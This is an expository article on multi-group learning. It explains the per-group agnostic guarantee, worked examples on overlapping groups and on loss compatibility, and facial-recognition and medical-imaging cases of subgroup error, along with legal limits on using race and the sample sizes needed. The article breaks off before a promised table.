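# Multi-group learning: low error on every subgroup at once

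## What a guarantee for every group says

Multi-group learning is a problem in the theory of machine learning. The learner receives data about a population, a collection of groups within it (women, people over 60, women over 60, the patients of one clinic) and a fixed set of predictors for comparison. It must produce a single predictor whose error on each group is close to the lowest error that any predictor in the set achieves on that group. The groups usually overlap. Rothblum and Yona gave the problem this form in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021). Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, had already studied an online version, in which people arrive one at a time and the learner must predict for each on arrival.

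A predictor with a low average error can still have a high error on some part of the population. A recent example comes from British police forces, which search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs for faces that match a picture from, say, a security camera. They do so about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory tested the matching software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using pictures of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs. At a match threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person in 99.0% of searches where that person was in the reference set, and wrongly returned a match in 2.7% of searches where the person was absent.

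That 2.7% averages over very different false-match rates, which were 0.04% for White volunteers, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Looking at one attribute at a time would have hidden much of the problem, since the rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The 9.9% is imprecise because it comes from only 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but a gap this large between Black women and Black men would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). Police rules require two people to check a match before anyone acts on it, and the Home Office has procured a replacement algorithm. But police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian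 article.

### Ordinary learning

The multi-group guarantee modifies an older one, which concerns only the average over everybody, so the older one comes first.

Each example is a pair (x, y). The input x is everything the predictor has to go on, such as a patient's record, and the label y is the thing to predict, such as whether the patient relapsed. A fixed but unknown probability distribution over such pairs stands for the population. The training sample consists of n independent draws from it. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the true label with a number between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error of a predictor f is its average loss over the population:

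L(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where E stands for the average over random draws of (x, y). Under the zero-one loss, L(f) is the share of people whom f gets wrong. Nobody can compute L(f) exactly without the whole population, but the learner can compute the average loss on the training sample, written Lₙ(f).

How low should L(f) be? Zero is usually hopeless, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The standard way out is to make the demand relative. Someone fixes a benchmark class H, for instance all linear rules or all small decision trees, and the learner has to do about as well as the best member of H. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, it must return a predictor f such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

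L(f) ≤ min{ L(h) : h in H } + ε.

Theorists call this agnostic learning, because it does not assume that any benchmark predictor is perfect. (The "PAC" in Rothblum and Yona's title is short for "probably approximately correct": δ accounts for the "probably" and ε for the "approximately".)

The standard method is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, which returns the benchmark predictor with the lowest average loss on the training sample. The reason it works takes one line. Suppose the sample is large enough that Lₙ(h) lies within ε/2 of L(h) for every h in H. Write ĥ for the predictor that ERM returns and h* for the one that is truly best. Then

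L(ĥ) ≤ Lₙ(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ Lₙ(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L(h*) + ε.

The middle inequality holds because ĥ has the lowest average on the sample. ERM always returns a member of H, which isn't a problem in ordinary learning but is a serious restriction when there are several groups.

### Why a small group barely moves an average

Let g be a group, meaning a subset of the possible inputs. Its mass P(g) is the share of the population that belongs to it, and the group error L(f | g) is the average loss of f on its members alone. Overall error is then a weighted average of the error inside the group and the error outside it:

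L(f) = P(g) · L(f | g) + (1 − P(g)) · L(f | not g).

Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population, and two predictors each err on 5% of everyone else. The first also errs on 5% of the group, so its overall error is 5.0%. The second errs on 40% of the group, but its overall error is still only 5.7%. A learner with a tolerance of one percentage point could return either predictor and satisfy the ordinary guarantee.

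A shortage of data on small groups sometimes causes this, but Rothblum and Yona give an example in which more data would not help. The benchmark class H contains hyperplanes (flat boundaries with one answer on each side), and there are two groups, a large one T and a small one S. Each group has a hyperplane with very low error on it, but the two hyperplanes differ, and T's does badly on S. Minimizing average error can then mean choosing T's hyperplane, even with an infinite sample. That choice is correct by the standard of average error, but it fails the multi-group standard because H contains a predictor that does far better on S.

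A version of this problem in medical imaging is called hidden stratification. Tosh and Hsu (2021) discuss it in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, drawing on earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Some aggressive lung cancers are rarer than other types, so a training procedure may reach higher overall accuracy with a classifier that makes most of its mistakes on images of the aggressive cancers, for which a missed diagnosis is worst.

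### The guarantee

The multi-group guarantee replaces the single inequality of agnostic learning with one inequality per group. Given a group family G, the learner must return a predictor f such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

L(f | g) ≤ min{ L(h | g) : h in H } + ε, for every g in G.

The difference between L(f | g) and the minimum on the right is the excess error of f on g. The guarantee requires every group's excess error to be at most ε. If G includes the whole population, the ordinary agnostic guarantee is a special case.

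The order of the quantifiers matters most in this guarantee. The learner must choose a single f before anyone names a group. A woman of 63 belongs to "women", "people over 60" and "women over 60", but she gets one prediction, which counts towards the error of all three groups.

The words "for every g in G" are inside the probability statement, so with probability at least 1 − δ, all the inequalities hold at once. A separate 95% guarantee for each group would be much weaker, because in a family of a thousand groups it could allow 50 failures on average.

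Finally, the minimum is inside "for every g", so the guarantee compares f on each group with the benchmark predictor that is best for that group, even if that predictor is useless for everybody else. Comparing f on each group with the benchmark that is best overall would be a much easier test, because a learner that knew that benchmark could return it and have zero excess on every group.

The face-search test shows how the best benchmark can vary between groups. Here the benchmark class is the five thresholds in the National Physical Laboratory's results, which run from 0.7 to 0.9. If half the searches in each group are for someone in the database, and a missed match and a false match each count as one error, the best threshold for Black women is 0.85, with errors in 1.6% of searches against about 5% at 0.8. For White men the best is 0.8, with errors in 0.6% of searches against 1.5% at 0.85.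 These figures come from 60 women and 86 men, so they illustrate the point but are not a basis for setting a threshold. They do show that using either of these two thresholds for everyone leaves one of the groups with some excess error.

Whenever the guarantee fails, the evidence is a specific group g and a benchmark h that beats f on g by more than ε. Blum and Lykouris define fairness in the same way. They call a rule unfair to a group if another rule in the family does significantly better on that group, and say the better rule "witnesses" the unfairness. The guarantee doesn't require different groups to have equal errors. Blum and Lykouris argue that in many settings people want accurate predictions, whether or not some other group gets equally accurate ones. If a hospital has too little data to predict well for a minority, deliberately worsening its predictions for the majority would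 make the errors more equal without helping anyone.

The guarantee is also relative to G and H. If every predictor in H is poor on some group, f may be poor on it as well. A group missing from G gets no protection. Rothblum and Yona say that the choice of G and H needs its own scrutiny.

Very small groups need an allowance of some kind, since a sample may contain few of their members or none. Rothblum and Yona require the inequality only for groups whose mass is at least some threshold γ. Tosh and Hsu let the tolerance depend on the group, so that it shrinks as the number of training examples from the group grows. A third option is to weight each group's excess error by its mass, as Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, does:

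P(g) · ( L(f | g) − L(h | g) ) ≤ ε, for every g in G and every h in H.

Dividing the weighted guarantee by P(g) bounds the excess error on the group itself, by at most ε/γ for any group of mass at least γ. If a paper reports a weighted tolerance of 0.01, the excess error is at most 2 percentage points on a group that makes up half the population, but it can be up to 20 points on a group with a mass of 5%. For a group with a mass of 1%, the bound is 100 points, which is no constraint because excess error can never be larger than that.

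### A population with three regions

The guarantee can be impossible for any predictor in the benchmark class to meet but easy for one outside it. In the following example, the population has three regions. Regions a and b each hold a quarter of the people, and the label is always 0 in a and always 1 in b. Region c holds the remaining half, where the label is 1 with probability 5/8 and nothing in the input indicates which people have that label. The benchmark class has two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1". The family has two groups, {a, c} and {b, c}, each containing 3/4 of the population.

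"Always 1" is wrong on everyone in a and on 3/8 of the people in c, for an overall error of 1/4 + 1/2 · 3/8 = 7/16. "Always 0" is wrong on everyone in b and on 5/8 of the people in c, for an overall error of 9/16. So with enough data, ERM returns "always 1". The error on a group is the sum of the errors in its two regions, divided by 3/4.

| Predictor | Everyone | Group {a, c} | Group {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
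| Always 0 | 9/16 | 5/12 | 3/4 |
| Always 1 | 7/16 | 7/12 | 1/4 |
| 0 on a, 1 on b and c | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

ERM's choice errs on 7/12 of the members of {a, c} and "always 0" errs on 5/12, so ERM's excess error there is 1/6. Switching to "always 0" removes that excess but raises the error on the other group from 1/4 to 3/4, an excess of 1/2. Therefore, no benchmark predictor meets the guarantee for any tolerance below 1/6.

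Randomizing between the two benchmarks still leaves an excess error of at least 1/8 on at least one group. If the predictor predicts 1 with probability p for everybody, its excess error is p/6 on {a, c} and (1 − p)/2 on {b, c}. Both equal 1/8 at p = 3/4, and any other p makes one of them larger.

The predictor in the last row uses the region to predict 0 on a and 1 on b and c. It errs on a quarter of each group. That equals the error of the best benchmark on {b, c} and is 1/6 lower than that of the best benchmark on {a, c}, so the excess error on {a, c} is negative, which the guarantee allows. The predictor simply combines the two benchmarks, but it does not belong to H.

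The pattern is general. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "necessarily improper". Learning is improper when the output may lie outside the benchmark class. The best benchmarks for different groups typically disagree, but the learner has to output one rule, so that rule generally combines several benchmarks. ERM over H cannot produce such a combination, however much data it receives.

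### Disjoint groups and overlapping groups

If no two groups share a member, the problem splits into a separate ordinary learning problem for each group. *Algorithms for multi-group learning* (Hsu, 2023) gives a method for a finite number of disjoint groups. The method runs ERM once per group, using only that group's examples, and predicts for a new person by applying the predictor of the one group that contains them. On each group, the combined predictor matches the benchmark that ERM found there, so each group's guarantee follows from the ordinary one. If the groups in the three-region example were {a} and {b, c}, this method would combine "always 0" and "always 1" into the predictor in the last row of the table. Hsu also counts groups as easy when they are nested, meaning that any two are either disjoint or one contains the other.

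This recipe fails with the original groups because they overlap. Separate training gives "always 0" for {a, c} and "always 1" for {b, c}. People in a or b belong to only one group, so the learner can use that group's predictor. But the half of the population in c belongs to both groups, and the two predictors give opposite answers there. If the learner uses "always 0" in c, the error is 5/12 on both groups, which is fine for {a, c} but leaves {b, c} with an excess of 1/6. If it uses "always 1" in c, the error is 1/4 on both groups.

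So the two predictors disagree, but the groups have no conflict of interest. "Always 0" is the best benchmark for {a, c} only because of region a, where it is never wrong. In region c it errs on 5/8 of the people, and the members of {a, c} are better off without it there. Under the zero-one loss, the prediction most likely to be right for a given input is the same whichever group is doing the counting. Someone who knew the whole distribution could therefore give every input its best prediction and satisfy the guarantee for any G and any H. (Some other losses do create a real conflict in the overlap, which limits the choice of loss.)

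The learner does not know the distribution, though. Hsu points out that the mass of each group and the error of each benchmark on it cannot determine which group's rule should take precedence where groups overlap. The answer may also depend on how much of the population lies in the overlap.

One direct solution is to divide the population into regions whose members all belong to exactly the same groups, and train separately on each. Here those regions are a, b and c, and ERM on each recovers the last row of the table. In principle this always works, because the error on a group is a weighted average of the errors on its regions. A predictor within ε of the best benchmark on every region is therefore within ε of the best benchmark on every group.

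The difficulty is that a family of k groups can split the population into as many as 2ᵏ regions. With 20 groups that is more than a million, and most would contain few or no training examples. Sun and colleagues prove that this method performs poorly when there are many groups, whereas the penalty for better methods grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In some applications there are too many groups to list. Okoroafor gives the example of a hospital model where the groups are all the sets of patients that a small decision tree can pick out from their records.

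### The online version

Blum and Lykouris met the overlap problem in a setting without a training sample. People arrive in rounds, for example as applicants for a loan. Each may belong to several groups. In each round the learner sees the recommendations of a set of rules, decides which one to follow, and afterwards learns the loss of every rule. There is no fixed population behind the sequence, and an adversary may choose the losses. In place of excess error, Blum and Lykouris measure regret, and they measure it group by group:

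regret on g = (the learner's total loss on members of g) − min{ total loss of h on members of g : h in H }.

Blum and Lykouris show that the learner can keep regret low on all groups at once, even when they overlap: for each group, the average regret per member tends to zero as more members arrive. They also interpret this result in terms of incentives. If a group left and set up its own lending agency, using the best single rule for its members, it would gain essentially nothing in the long run.

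The rules that the learner is compared against can also differ from group to group. A group or an outside party that notices poor treatment may propose a new rule for that group's members, and the learner then has to do about as well as that rule on them.

Rothblum and Yona extended the question to the setting with a training sample and a fixed population. They asked separately whether a predictor satisfying the guarantee exists for a given loss and whether a learner can find one from a reasonable number of examples.

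## Choosing the loss, the benchmark and the groups

A multi-group guarantee requires fixing a loss, a benchmark class H and a group family G before training. The guarantee can be impossible to meet with the wrong loss, or easy to meet but nearly worthless with a poor choice of H or G.

### Losses that score one person at a time

Rothblum and Yona call a loss decomposable if a group's error is the average of its members' individual losses. The zero-one loss is decomposable. So is the squared loss (f(x) − y)², which suits predictors that output probabilities. As with the zero-one loss, giving every input its best prediction meets the guarantee for any decomposable loss, so a suitable predictor always exists. Write ℓ(z, y) for the loss of predicting z when the label is y, and let

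f\*(x) = the z that minimizes E[ ℓ(z, y) | x ].

No benchmark h can have a lower expected loss at x, because h(x) is one of the options that f\* already considered. Averaging over the members of a group preserves the inequality, so

L(f\* | g) ≤ L(h | g), for every group g and every predictor h.

Under the squared loss, f\* predicts the probability that the label is 1.

The loss can be larger for worse mistakes. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm, and f\* then predicts cancer whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1/11. The argument still applies because each mistake has the same loss in every group where it counts.

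### When the average of two error rates fails

The false positive rate is the share of people with label 0 who get the prediction 1, and the false negative rate is the share of people with label 1 who get the prediction 0. Many people use the average of the two, which equals one minus balanced accuracy, as the loss when one label is rare. Blum and Lykouris show that, with this loss, there may be no predictor that meets the guarantee.

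Their example has two groups of equal size, A and B, and 20% of each group lies in the overlap. Everyone only in A has label 1, and everyone only in B has label 0. In the overlap, the labels are fair coin flips that the input doesn't help predict. So 90% of A has label 1, and 90% of B has label 0.

Suppose a predictor is right about everyone outside the overlap and predicts 1 with probability p inside it. All of A's members with label 0 are in the overlap, so the false positive rate on A is p. The false negative rate on A is (1 − p)/9, because only one ninth of A's members with label 1 are in the overlap. The average of the two rates is (1 + 8p)/18 on A and, by the same reasoning, (9 − 8p)/18 on B.

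| Prediction in the overlap | Average rate on A | Average rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (p = 0) | 1/18 | 9/18 |
| Coin flip (p = 1/2) | 5/18 | 5/18 |
| Always 1 (p = 1) | 9/18 | 1/18 |

If H contains the predictors in the top and bottom rows, the best predictor in H for each group has an average loss of 1/18 on that group. But any single predictor's average losses on the two groups add up to 10/18, so its loss on at least one group is 5/18 or more, which is about 22 percentage points above the benchmark. More data would not help, because the table would be the same even if the whole distribution were known.

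The conflict arises because the same mistake has a different weight in each group. A has few members with label 0 and B has many, so a false positive in the overlap adds nine times as much to A's false positive rate as to B's. Under the zero-one loss it would add the same amount to both groups' errors, and every choice of p would give both groups an error of 10%. Blum and Lykouris prove that the same problem arises with the larger of the false positive and false negative rates, and with any fixed weighting that gives both some weight. A developer mainly worried about missed cases should therefore put a fixed penalty on each one, as in the cancer example, rather than weight the rates.

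### Which losses are compatible

Being decomposable is sufficient but not necessary. Rothblum and Yona call a loss compatible if a suitable predictor exists for every distribution, benchmark class, group family and tolerance. Their criterion is that the loss be "f-proper", which means that some fixed recipe r(x, p) gives the lowest possible loss in every population (f is their letter for the recipe). The recipe makes a prediction from an input x and the probability p that its label is 1, and can use no other information about the population.

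Every f-proper loss is compatible. Restricting the population to one group leaves the probability p at each input unchanged, so f gives the same predictions for the group as for the whole population, and they are optimal on every group. The average of error rates is not f-proper for any f. A person in the overlap of A and B has p = 1/2 in both groups, but the best prediction is 0 when the population is A and 1 when it is B.

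The converse holds for unambiguous losses, where a population of identical inputs has exactly one best prediction. These best predictions define a recipe. Suppose another predictor h′ does better than the recipe overall in some population. Let the groups be every single input plus the whole population, and let H contain both h′ and the recipe's predictor. A predictor must then follow the recipe to do well on every single-input group, but must beat the recipe to do well on the whole population. No predictor can do both for a small enough tolerance, so the loss is not compatible.

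Calibration loss meets the criterion, although it isn't an average over individuals. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people to whom it assigns a probability of 0.8 turn out to have label 1, and calibration loss measures the departure from this. Whether 0.8 is a good prediction for one patient depends on who else gets 0.8. If two equally common kinds of patient relapse with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, predicting 0.8 for everyone is perfectly calibrated on the two kinds together but wrong by 0.1 on each separately. The true probabilities are calibrated on both kinds and on any other group, so the recipe is simply r(x, p) = p. (Calibration within every group is the idea behind multicalibration. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) shows that it extends to means and quantiles, each of which minimizes some loss, but not to variances.)

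Rothblum and Yona give a second loss that fails, which combines the error with a penalty for treating similar people differently. In their example, 80% of people are only in group S, 10% are only in group T and 10% are in both. The label is 0 for people only in S and 1 for everyone else, and H contains "always 0" and "always 1". People only in S count as similar to people in both groups. The loss on a group is 0.2 times the error plus 0.8 times the chance that two random members of the group are similar but get different predictions. A yes-or-no predictor that predicts 0 for the people in both groups is wrong about at least half of T, so its excess loss on T is at least 0.1. If it predicts 1 for them, it must either give similar people in S different predictions or be wrong about most of S, so its excess loss on S is at least 0.13.

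The second example, the similarity penalty, shows that a loss can be incompatible without being hard to estimate. The false positive rate alone couldn't show this, because no fixed sample size is enough to estimate it when label 0 is extremely rare.

### A benchmark worth matching

Excess error can be small because the benchmarks are bad. Suppose half of a clinic's patients relapse, and a blood test in their records predicts relapse perfectly. If H contains only "always relapse" and "never relapse", the best benchmark is wrong on half the patients, and a predictor that flips a coin has no excess error. If H also contained a rule that predicts relapse from the blood test, the permitted error would fall from 1/2 + ε to ε. Reports of excess error should therefore include the best benchmark's error on each group.

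A larger H sets a higher standard and requires more data, but the resulting predictor isn't always better. Blum and Lykouris give an example in which everyone belongs to a group B and half of them also belong to a smaller group S. One rule has a loss of 0 outside S but 1 inside it, and another has a loss of 0.2 on S. An online algorithm called AdaNormalHedge learns to use each rule where it works, for an average loss of 0.1. If B then contributes a third rule, with a loss of 0.2 on everyone, B's own average loss rises to at least 0.15. This happens because the algorithm judges each rule on its whole record, so the third rule displaces the one that was perfect outside S. The guarantee still holds, because 0.15 is below the third rule's loss of 0.2.

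### Which groups to list

Low error on women and on Black people does not guarantee low error on Black women, as the British face-search test showed. To predict employment in California, Hsu uses a family of 12 groups consisting of everyone, seven racial groups, two sexes and two age groups. Including every combination of these attributes, with any of them left unspecified, would give 72 groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups.

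*Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (Deng, Hsu and Liu, 2024) describes two extremes in the choice of groups. If the only group is the whole population, the problem is ordinary learning. If every individual is a separate group, the task may be impossible, because the learner might never see the same input twice. A useful family of groups lies between these extremes, and a richer family needs more data.

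Combinations of attributes also produce very small groups. In a sample of 10,000 people, a group with a mass of 0.1% has about ten members. If the predictor errs on 20% of the group, an estimate of that error from ten people has a standard error of 13 percentage points. This is why Rothblum and Yona's guarantee covers only groups with at least a minimum mass γ. But in a country of 10 million people, setting γ to 1% excludes groups of fewer than 100,000 people. Small groups can be merged into one large enough to qualify, but the guarantee then covers only their average error.

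Blum and Lykouris suggest adding the whole population as an extra group, which represents the designer's interest in low overall error. This is unnecessary if the listed groups are disjoint and include everyone, because overall error is then a weighted average of the group errors. Otherwise, some people may belong to no listed group, and without the extra group the guarantee would not limit their errors.

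### Subtypes that nobody labelled

Some of the most important groups are not labelled in the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test images by whether they showed one.

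The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Cases without a drain may be harder for any model, so the gap alone does not prove excess error, but it does show that the overall AUC is a poor guide to performance on those cases.

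The same researchers found a smaller gap in hip fractures, where a model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. They tried three ways of finding such subtypes:

- Experts can define and label subtypes in advance, but they will miss any that they don't think of.
- An auditor can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but may not notice rare ones.
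- An algorithm can cluster the test images by the model's internal features, and people can then inspect the clusters with many errors.

Clustering worked on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the known subtypes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason why clustering can fail: training tends to make deep networks insensitive to nuisance variation, so their internal features may not reflect the differences between images that cause the errors. Recorded categories such as age or sex are not a reliable substitute. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information most readily available to developers.

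A multi-group guarantee can protect an unlabelled subtype S, but only if some listed group g nearly coincides with it. Hsu gives a condition for this:

P(in exactly one of g and S) ≤ ε · min{ P(g), P(S) }.

When this holds and losses lie between 0 and 1, any predictor's errors on g and S differ by at most ε. So the learned predictor's error on S is within ε of its error on g, which is within ε of the best benchmark's error on g, which is within ε of the best benchmark's error on S. Its excess error on S is therefore at most 3ε.

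The condition is strict. For a subtype that makes up 2% of patients and a tolerance of 0.05, g and S may differ on at most 0.1% of patients, or one for every 20 in the subtype. A listed group that contains the whole subtype but is five times as large differs from it on 8% of patients. A listed group must also be a set of inputs. "Images without a chest drain" is one, but a tumour type that only a biopsy can identify may not correspond to any set of images. Tosh and Hsu conclude that hidden subtypes may call for rich, even infinite, group families.

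### Choices that empty the guarantee

A developer can exploit this freedom. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate against a group could delete the features that identify it, so that no set of inputs corresponds to the group. If the group stays in the family, the decision-maker could instead fill H with rules that are bad for that group. Either way, the predictor could satisfy the guarantee even if it were trained and tested honestly.

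This is why they call for separate scrutiny of G and H. That is fair, since the theorem takes both as given, but the scrutiny is hard to do because the reviewer would need to know which features the developer deleted and which better rules were available.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) offers a practical way to let outsiders make some of these choices instead of the developer. They examine a trained model and submit pairs, each consisting of a group on which the model does poorly and a rule that does better there. An algorithm then checks the claimed improvement on held-out data. Nobody has to fix the groups or the class of rules in advance, and both can be arbitrarily complex. But the groups are still defined by the model's inputs, so outsiders cannot submit a group if the features that identify it are missing from those inputs.

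### Whether the predictor may lawfully use group membership

The proof that a suitable predictor exists assumes that the input reveals which groups a person belongs to. Without that information, the guarantee can be impossible even under the zero-one loss. Suppose two groups have identical records, but the label is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other. Always predicting 0 gives no error on the first group, and always predicting 1 gives none on the second, but any predictor based only on these records has an error of at least 1/2 on one of the groups. Legal limits on the use of race or sex can therefore determine whether the guarantee is achievable.

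US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (using a neutral practice that has unequal effects without sufficient justification). A predictor that applies different rules to Black and White applicants is open to a claim of disparate treatment, even if it is more accurate for both groups.

The clearest prohibition is in Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, which since 1991 has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, even for a legitimate business reason. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) discusses what this means for a promotion algorithm that weights some variables differently for white and nonwhite candidates. A multi-group predictor with racial groups may do the same. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that using race to build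 a model is not always discrimination, and that it needs special justification only when it is.

Developments in 2026 have made such uses riskier. On June 2, in *Allen v. Milligan*, the Supreme Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution", which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes as the first such declaration. A week later, the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch, said that the government's traditional approach to disparate impact in employment is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) describes the Court's growing commitment to colorblindness as a threat even to voluntary efforts to make AI fair with respect to race.

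The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the disparate-impact rule is still in Title VII and that an agency cannot repeal it. An employer could therefore face one claim for a predictor with unequal effects and another for a race-based correction. For credit, a federal rule in effect since July 21, 2026 removes disparate impact from the regulations, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree. The rule also prohibits or restricts special lending programs that target customers by race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

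It is unclear how US courts would treat a multi-group predictor. Measuring errors by race is probably the safest use of group membership, because it changes nobody's outcome. Applying race-specific rules to new applicants is the riskiest, and using race only in training falls somewhere in between. Groups defined by hospital or scanner type do not raise this problem directly.

In the EU, the developer first has to establish whether it may process the data at all. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act uses the same categories and leaves data protection law in place except in two of its own articles. One of these, Article 4a, concerns bias.

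The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

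This permission can cover measuring a predictor's error by ethnic group and correcting the predictor in training. It fits less well with a predictor that needs each new person's ethnicity as an input. The permission is exceptional and keeps the original Act's safeguards, including deleting the data once the developer has corrected the bias. Even when processing the data is permitted, applying different rules to people of different ethnic origins may still be unlawful discrimination.

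## How much data is needed, and why the number of groups matters

With the loss, the benchmark class and the groups settled, the developer needs to know how many training examples to collect. For finite G and H, the number grows in proportion to

ln(|G|·|H| / δ) / (γ·ε²),

where ln is the natural logarithm, γ is the mass of the smallest group, ε is the tolerance and δ is the failure probability. The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm, so a million groups need little more data than a thousand if the smallest group stays the same size. But adding groups often means adding smaller ones, and γ is outside the logarithm.

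### Estimating one group's error

Take a predictor f and a group g, both chosen before anyone looks at the data, and suppose the sample contains m members of g. Their average loss, written Lₙ(f | g), is an estimate of the group error L(f | g). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the estimate is off by more than t:

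P( |Lₙ(f | g) − L(f | g)| > t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For an estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, we set t and δ to 0.05, so m is 3.69/0.005, or 738 members. The usual formula for an opinion poll's margin of error gives 385. Hoeffding's figure is higher because it holds for every sample size and every loss between 0 and 1, whereas the poll formula relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable at the tiny failure probabilities that arise when there are many groups.

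### A thousand groups at once

If the estimates for 1,000 groups are all to be accurate at once with 95% confidence, each one has to be more reliable than that. The union bound shows how much more: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if each of K estimates fails with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Putting δ/K in place of δ gives

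m = ln(2K/δ) / (2t²).

The required m grows with the logarithm of the number of groups because Hoeffding's bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as m grows. At t = 0.05, every 1,382 extra members divide the bound by 1,000, which is enough to cover 1,000 times as many groups.

A weaker inequality would give a very different answer. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance of the losses, and its failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The members needed from each group would then grow in proportion to the number of groups:

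| Number of groups | Members of each, by Hoeffding | Members of each, by Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 2 billion |

The union bound holds even when the estimates are not independent, so the groups can overlap in any way. One person's record can count towards the estimates for hundreds of groups.

Increasing precision takes more data than adding groups. Halving t to 0.025 for a single group raises the requirement from 738 members to 2,952, the same increase as going from one group to 64,000 at the original precision.

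### Every benchmark on every group

So far the predictor was fixed in advance, but a learner chooses among benchmarks after seeing the data. The benchmark with the lowest average loss in the sample may just have been lucky, so its average tends to be too optimistic. The remedy is to make the estimates accurate for every benchmark on every group, so that they hold for whichever one the learner picks. There are |G|·|H| pairs of a group and a benchmark, and the union bound applies to them in the same way. Write N(g) for the number of members of g in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

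|L(h | g) − Lₙ(h | g)| ≤ √( ln(2·|G|·|H|/δ) / (2·N(g)) ), for every g in G and every h in H.

Theorists call this uniform convergence. With 1,000 groups and 1,000 benchmarks there are a million pairs, so 3,501 members of each group are enough for a precision of 0.05.

When all these estimates are within ε/2 of the truth, running ERM on each group's members finds a benchmark whose excess error on that group is at most ε, by the same argument as in ordinary learning. For ε = 0.05, the estimates must be within 0.025 of the truth, which raises the number of members needed from 3,501 to 14,004.

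This gives a good benchmark for each group, but the learner still has to combine them into one predictor. Tosh and Hsu prove that this need not change the order of the bound. Their algorithm, which uses sleeping experts, produces a randomized predictor whose excess error on every group is at most a constant times

√( ln(|G|·|H|/δ) / N(g) ).

Someone who knew in advance that only group g mattered could run ERM on its members and get the same expression without |G|. So if there are as many groups as benchmarks, covering every group at most about doubles the number of members needed from each, ignoring constants.

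Those constants are too loose for planning how much data to collect. The first version of Tosh and Hsu's paper states them explicitly, and with 1,000 groups, 1,000 benchmarks and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound works out to about 50 million members of each group. The figure of 14,004 is a better rough guide, although it covers only the choice of a benchmark for each group. Either way, the developer should check the finished predictor on new data.

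### From group members to a total sample

The formulas so far give the number of members needed from each group. A random sample of n people contains about n·P(g) members of group g, so the total sample size is about the required number of members divided by the smallest group mass, γ. Getting 3,501 members of a group with a mass of 1% takes about 350,000 people. The sample should be slightly larger because the number of members varies by chance. If there are 1,000 groups, each with a mass of at least 1%, sampling about 8% more people gives a 95% chance that every group reaches 3,501 members.

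If the sample size is fixed, small groups get less precise estimates. The next table shows each group's margin of error at 95% confidence, in percentage points, in a sample of 100,000 people. The margins are for groups with exactly their expected number of members.

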